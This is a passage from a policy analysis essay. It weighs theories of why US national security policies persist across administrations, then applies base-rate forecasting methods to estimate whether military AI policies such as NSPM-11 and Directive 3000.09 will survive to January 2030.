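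Reviewers of Glennon mostly accept that the agencies are powerful but think he understates the president's control. The University of Virginia's *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* makes this objection and also suspects that he stylized the theory on purpose. Healy tallied who prevailed in four of Obama's decisions about war, and counted the troop surge in Afghanistan and the increase in drone strikes as wins for the officials. Officials generally opposed the intervention in Libya, and some were reluctant to fight the Islamic State, but Obama did both anyway. The officials therefore prevailed about half the time, although Healy chose the four decisions and judged the results himself.

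In *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, Clifford Bob, a political scientist at Duquesne University, raises the more basic problem that it is hard to tell who belongs to the network. Bush's senior officials, for instance, pushed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support the invasion of Iraq, which looks like elected leaders using the agencies. Who belongs matters because a stronger president would help if unelected officials were the problem, but would make things worse if presidents were.

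Bob also reports Glennon's argument that a few defeats help the officials, because they make elected leaders appear to be in charge. This makes the theory very hard to refute, since even the network's losses can be explained as helping to hide its power. The Pentagon's defeat on landmines, for example, could be one it was happy to accept. Glennon's other replies are more modest. He told Tufts Now that decisions such as the raid that killed Osama bin Laden are exceptions to a general pattern of deference. Healy quotes him as claiming to predict "only tendency over time" and as accepting that "explanations overlap". This modest version of the theory withstands the reviewers' criticisms, but it is also compatible with most of the rival explanations.

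Glennon disagrees with Goldsmith, arguing that the agreement among the three branches is "synthetic" because the president, Congress and the courts reach it by deferring to national security officials rather than by checking one another. He also doubts that the public shares it. In a July 2013 Pew poll, 47% of Americans were more concerned that antiterrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35% that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. The poll was taken weeks after the first Snowden leaks, so it is weak evidence about opinion in 2012, when Goldsmith described a remarkable consensus.

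Goldsmith would say that a president learns from the morning briefing how dangerous the world is, while Glennon would say that the president is hearing from people with an interest in the programs under discussion. The public record can't settle this, because the agencies that run the programs also write the briefing. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's figure that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. A president who comes to value the program through the briefing may well be right about its usefulness, but has had little chance to find out what other sources could have supplied.

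### A president who replaces the officials

Glennon's theory depends on officials staying in place, so it should work best when few leave. He names 16 senior people who served under both Bush and Obama, including the defense secretary, Robert Gates, and the FBI director, Robert Mueller. Goldsmith says Obama kept an unusual number of top officials. In 2009, limits changed in one of six cases.

Trump, by contrast, arrived in 2025 intent on controlling the agencies, and his defense secretary soon fired the top lawyers of three armed services. Limits changed in four of eight cases. This is consistent with long-serving officials holding limits in place, but another possible explanation is that Trump wanted looser rules than Obama did. The comparison is also crude because one of the four changes, the new reporting duty on autonomous weapons, came from Congress and tightened the rules.

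Glennon's account concentrates on officials' appetite for power and gives little attention to their role in preserving limits. Goldsmith recounts that the CIA told the White House in late 2005 that it would not continue its interrogation program, because it read a new law as making the program illegal. The president read the law differently. The agency used harsh methods again in 2007, but even a temporary refusal suggests that it did not want every power it could get.

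Rudesill (2025), in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics*, sees the same instinct under Trump. He argues that the professional ethics of lawyers, soldiers and intelligence officers act as checks on abuse, and that a president seeking total control will inevitably collide with them. He cites as evidence resignation letters from respected government lawyers, some associated with the political right. These letters show that some officials objected, but not that their objections changed any policy. In an afterword to the paperback edition of his book, Glennon rejects the idea that people can or should rely on the security bureaucracy to stop an authoritarian president.

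### Preferences, powers and limits

Glennon's account best explains what agencies ask for. Career staff, budgets and missions outlast elections, and the requests hardly ever changed. That consistency is also the easiest to explain, since few organizations ask for less money or authority. The one apparent exception, interrogation in 2009, followed years of court rulings, investigations and bad publicity, which is the mechanism Goldsmith describes, operating inside an agency.

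For powers, it is more useful to ask how many people have to agree before anything changes. Congress, the White House and the phone makers could each block the FBI's plans for access to encrypted messages, so the FBI continued to lack that power. The power to carry out drone strikes lasted because nobody had to renew it. Congress must reauthorize Section 702 every few years, and the law lapsed when Democrats withheld their votes. Goldsmith's emphasis on Congress and the courts covers much of this, but it needs to include expiring laws, which do not stay settled, and private companies, which can be as much of an obstacle as courts.

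When the White House or the Pentagon set limits without Congress, the president's own views usually explain them best, as with the drone rules, landmine policy and NSM-25. Directive 3000.09 is an exception. It survived every change of administration, perhaps because it bans no weapon.

Fear of blame helps explain where presidents feel free to act. They have moved most easily on mines, chip sales and the wording of strike rules, where an attack on Americans would be hard to trace to the decision. Blame does not explain encryption, where the San Bernardino and Pensacola killings gave politicians a strong reason to side with the FBI, yet Congress passed no legislation on it. Rivalry with China explains the broad direction of chip controls and military AI, but not their changes of course. Industry pressure matters most when an agency needs a particular company to build what it wants, and less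 when another supplier is willing to step in, as Anthropic found.

The record isn't enough to distinguish Trump's influence from his party's, or to tell whether long-serving officials persuade presidents or merely agree with them. If Section 702 collection stops in March 2027 because Congress declined to renew the law, that will be very hard to reconcile with the view that Congress's role is mostly symbolic.

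## Forecasting military AI policy from this record

The next presidential inauguration is on January 20, 2029. If the White House changes party then, forecasters can start from how often policies lasted through earlier handovers to estimate which parts of military AI policy will look the same a year later. They can do this without settling why those policies lasted.

### From marks to probabilities

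The obvious estimate is the share of past cases in which a policy survived, but with four cases that share is too confident. The agencies still wanted Section 702 a year after all four handovers, and a share of 4 out of 4 would make it certain that they will want it after the fifth. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a more cautious rule:

probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

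The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so with no real cases it gives 0.5. The agencies' wish to keep Section 702 persisted through all four handovers, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. The limits on drone strikes stayed the same at only one of the four, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate, so 40 successes in 40 cases give 0.98.

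A forecaster can also pool the four best-known policies: Section 702, drone strikes, chip controls and encryption. Chip controls have no mark for 2009, so the pool has 15 marks on each question. Preferences stayed the same in all 15, powers in 12 and limits in nine.

### Why 16 marks are not 16 cases

The four policies supply 15 marks, since chips has none for 2009, but all 15 come from the same four handovers. The policies marked at each handover shared a president, a set of appointees and a Congress, so the marks are weaker evidence than 15 independent ones would be.

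Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

effective number = marks / (1 + (marks per handover − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how strongly marks from the same handover tend to match. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of marks is 16 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 6.4. It would be 16 if marks from the same handover were independent and four if they always matched. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, since four handovers are too few to measure it. The effective number may also be lower than 6.4, because marks cluster by policy as well, which the formula ignores. The limits on encryption never changed, for example, while those on drones changed three times.

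The table applies the correction to the 15 actual marks, which are equivalent to about 6.3 independent ones. Its last column adds the 12 marks from interrogation, bulk phone records and landmines, without the correction.

| Chance of "kept" after one year | Four best-known policies | Corrected for clustering | With the reversed policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency preference | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
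| Power | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Limits | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The correction barely changes the estimate for limits but makes it much less certain. Under Laplace's assumptions, the true rate has an 80% chance of lying between roughly 0.45 and 0.75 if the 15 marks are independent, and between roughly 0.35 and 0.8 if they are equivalent to only 6.3 independent marks.

Adding the three reversed policies raised the estimates for powers and limits, when it should have lowered them. This happened because of the one-year window. Those policies were reversed seven times over whole presidencies, but only two of the reversals came in the first year.

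The chance that White House and Pentagon rules on drones and mines stay unchanged depends heavily on the period measured. They stayed unchanged through a presidency's first year in four of eight cases, for an estimated probability of 0.50. None of the eight lasted a whole presidency unchanged, which lowers the estimate to 0.10, although Trump's second term isn't over yet.

### How long other policies last

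Executive orders offer a much larger sample that isn't limited to famous cases. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found support for her theory that how long an order lasts depends on both its own features and the later political climate. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted in more than one group.

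Few of these changes come right after a handover. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Each figure is about 3% to 7% of the previous president's orders.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked Thrower's data and found errors, including 65 orders that listed the wrong revoking president. Her results were broadly similar after they corrected these errors, but adding or dropping other variables could turn most of the effects from positive to negative. The most robust finding was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with.

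Revocations also cluster. A single order that Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them all as obsolete or inactive, so the number of revocations is not a reliable measure of policy reversals.

The appendix to Lowande and Poznansky's study allows a closer comparison with NSPM-11, which Trump signed while his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Its figures imply the following rates for orders issued in that situation, leaving out those that directly move government property or personnel:

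- 8% were revoked in the next term if the next president came from the same party and that party still controlled Congress.
- 19% were revoked if the next president came from the other party and government was divided.
- 28% were revoked if the next president came from the other party and that party controlled Congress.

Most orders thus survive even a hostile successor, probably because many deal with matters the successor doesn't care about. NSPM-11 is more contested than a typical order, so its chance of being revoked is probably higher than these rates.

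The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan argue that laws passed by divided votes are more likely to change later. That fits the 2015 interrogation rule, which got 78 votes in the Senate and has remained in force since.

Crowd forecasts are a weaker check because the Metaculus tournament questions mostly ran for weeks and provide little evidence about American weapons rules three years away.

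### Adjusting the base rate

A base rate is only a start, and there are several reasons to move away from it.

The type of instrument matters most for limits. Of the 30 marks for limits, 12 concern rules that rested mainly on executive decisions: the drone rules, landmine policy, the military AI rules and the 2009 interrogation rules. Six of those 12 stayed the same (0.50). Another 16 concern limits based in statute, and 13 of those stayed the same (0.78). The other two are the phone records program in 2009, whose limits came from a court, and chips in 2017, before Congress passed the export control law.

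How officials draft a rule may also affect how long it lasts. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* takes up the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige's suggestion that this depends on how an order is drafted inside the executive branch. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for itself, while the White House issued NSM-25. The difference in how long they lasted fits Rudalevige's suggestion, but two documents can't confirm it.

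Some actions also leave little to undo. Lowande and Poznansky's figures imply a revocation rate of 14% for orders that deploy troops, set aside land or otherwise use government assets, half the rate for other orders. Those rates are for the situation NSPM-11 would face if a new party controlled both the White House and Congress. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered police forces to return some surplus military equipment, such as tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Pentagon had scrapped much of the equipment. Drones that the armed forces have already bought would likewise remain after the program that paid for them ended.

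Forecasters should also count who can block a change. A president can end NSPM-11 alone, while a new statute needs both chambers and usually the president. A directive stays in force if no one acts, but weapons funding needs a new vote every year. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidential policymaking, attributes a policy's survival to the power of interest groups. In the model, a president's order can strengthen a weak group, which then helps soften opposition to the policy. Companies that win military AI contracts under NSPM-11 could become such a group.

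Private control of the technology has mattered most where the government depended on a particular firm, as with encryption. It matters less to the four forecasts below because the Pentagon has several suppliers of AI models. NSPM-11 still allows dependence on one of them, since the White House text lets agencies that must drop an uncooperative company grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it. Company terms can also depend on government rules. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract follows Pentagon policy, so a looser directive would loosen the clause too.

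Finally, policies change within a term. A forecast made in December 2026 for January 2030 has to cover the last two years of Trump's presidency as well as the first year of the next one. NSPM-11 makes such changes more likely by requiring an annual review of Directive 3000.09.

### Four illustrative forecasts for January 2030

These forecasts assume that a Democrat takes office in January 2029, and each describes the situation on January 20, 2030. They illustrate the method, and a careful forecaster could defend different numbers.

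| Question | Probability | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI and autonomous weapons programs have at least 80% of their fiscal 2029 funding in fiscal 2030? | 75–90% | Spending laws and Pentagon budget tables, counted by purpose and not by program name |
| Has a president rescinded or replaced NSPM-11? | 35–55% | A published order or memorandum that names it |
| Does Directive 3000.09 still require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"? | 65–85% | The text in force on the Pentagon's website |
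| Does a statute forbid or restrict at least one military use of AI? | 40–65% | A section of an enacted law; reporting duties and statements of policy do not count |

**Funding.** Military AI programs continued after all three handovers since 2014, which gives 4/5, or 0.80. Across all eight policies, one of the 30 marks for power shows a reversal, which gives 30/32, or 0.94.

Congress has shown no wish to cut these programs. The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill for fiscal 2027 by 44 to 12, MeriTalk reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request for a list of priorities that includes drones. The compromise defense bill the House published has sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and on Army-style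 formations built around drones. By 2029 the Autonomous Warfare Command may also have its own staff and budget to defend.

The range is a little lower than the base rates because budgets vary more than programs do. For example, the Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare group was more than 200 times the 2026 amount. If a one-time bill paid for a large purchase in 2029, funding could fall by more than a fifth the next year even if support for the programs held. A late budget would make such a drop less likely, because Congress usually extends the previous year's funding when it misses its deadline, as it did for the armed forces for all of fiscal 2025.

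The closest precedents for NSPM-11 are eight sets of executive rules that a president inherited from the other party: Bush's interrogation rules, three on drones, three on landmines, and NSM-25. Successors replaced four of them within a year, which gives a replacement probability of 0.50, and all eight before the end of their terms, which gives 0.90. But these rules are in the sample largely because presidents fought over them, so 0.50 is probably too high for a typical directive. The 28% rate for executive orders is a reasonable lower figure, although it covers a full term.

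Trump could also replace the memorandum before he leaves, since AI is changing fast. If the chance of that is 10%, which is a guess, the overall probability of replacement ranges from 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.28, or 0.35, to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.55. A new president might also stop applying NSPM-11 without formally replacing it, as Biden did with Trump's drone rules in 2021. That would count as a "no" here, even though the policy had changed.

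The human judgment wording in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* dates from November 21, 2012, so it has now lasted 14 years. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 15/16 × 16/17 × 17/18, or 0.83, that it will last another three. That estimate assumes ordinary years, but Trump has ordered a rewrite. The only earlier rewrite, in 2023, kept the wording, and applying Laplace's rule to that single case gives a probability of 0.67 that this one will too.

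Both figures seem reasonable as the middle of the range. The wording is flexible enough that the Pentagon gains little by deleting it. The Senate Armed Services Committee also put it into its defense bill, along with a requirement that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That is modest evidence, because a weapon could "involve" humans without leaving them any real decision.

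A Democratic president could restore the wording if Trump's Pentagon had dropped it, or could replace it with something stricter, which would also count as a "no". The first possibility raises the estimate and the second lowers it, so the range stays close to the two starting figures.

None of the eight defense acts for 2019 through 2026 appears to have banned a military use of AI outright, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/10 chance that the next one will. If the 2027 act contains no such ban either, Congress will have three more chances to pass one before January 2030, and the same rule gives about a 23% chance that it will do so at least once.

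Conditions have changed enough to justify a higher figure. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted binding limits in June 2026, and Democrats, who wrote most of them, will control both chambers from January. If each of the next three acts has an independent 20% to 30% chance of including a limit, the chance that at least one does is 49% to 66%. The forecast range starts below 49% because the same opponents could block a limit every year, so the chances are not independent.

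A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is probably the easiest limit to pass. A bipartisan group including the Republican Ken Buck proposed one in 2023 (Arms Control Association). Passing one would settle the question as a "yes" without affecting any program the Pentagon is known to want. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that Congress's proposals leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

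The 2027 act may already contain some of the Senate's limits, in a title whose contents are not yet clear. If so, the question would be whether the law survives until 2030. The statutory limits on interrogation, phone records and access to encrypted data stayed the same in all ten of their marks, which gives a survival probability of 0.92.

### How far to trust the numbers

The sample is so small that one debatable judgment can change an estimate. If the limits on drones in 2017 had counted as kept, the estimate for drones would rise from 0.33 to 0.50. Wide ranges partly allow for this. Without this record, though, people usually forecast from the latest news, and in 2018 they might have expected Google's withdrawal to end Project Maven.

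The four forecasts also can't show whether the method works. They depend on the same president and Congress, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would. For example, a new president who cares about military AI would make both the end of NSPM-11 and a new statute more likely.

The choice of reference class is harder to defend. The starting probability that NSPM-11 will be replaced could be 0.28 or 0.90, depending on the class. The difference comes partly from the length of time and partly from whether the class contains ordinary orders or ones that presidents fought over. Calculation can't settle which class NSPM-11 belongs to. Because the classes disagree, this forecast deserves less confidence than the one on funding, where different classes give similar answers.

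The third objection is that 2025 broke with the past, so older cases no longer apply. Trump rescinded 78 Biden policies on his first day back, compared with 11 of Obama's orders in all of 2017. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026) counts 292 executive orders between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026, more than Obama or George W. Bush signed in eight years. The marks for limits also changed more often in 2025. At the earlier handovers, 17 of 22 stayed the same, which gives 0.75. In 2025, four of eight did, which gives 0.50.

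But eight marks from one handover are very weak evidence of a lasting change, because with the same correlation of 0.5 they count as fewer than two independent cases. The number of executive orders is also a poor measure of change in military AI, since most orders deal with other subjects. NSM-25 outlasted the first-day revocations by more than 16 months.

A break would affect the four forecasts differently. A successor who copied Trump's methods would be more likely to revoke NSPM-11 early, perhaps on the first day. The funding forecast would change much less, because Trump's Pentagon kept and enlarged the programs it inherited from Biden.
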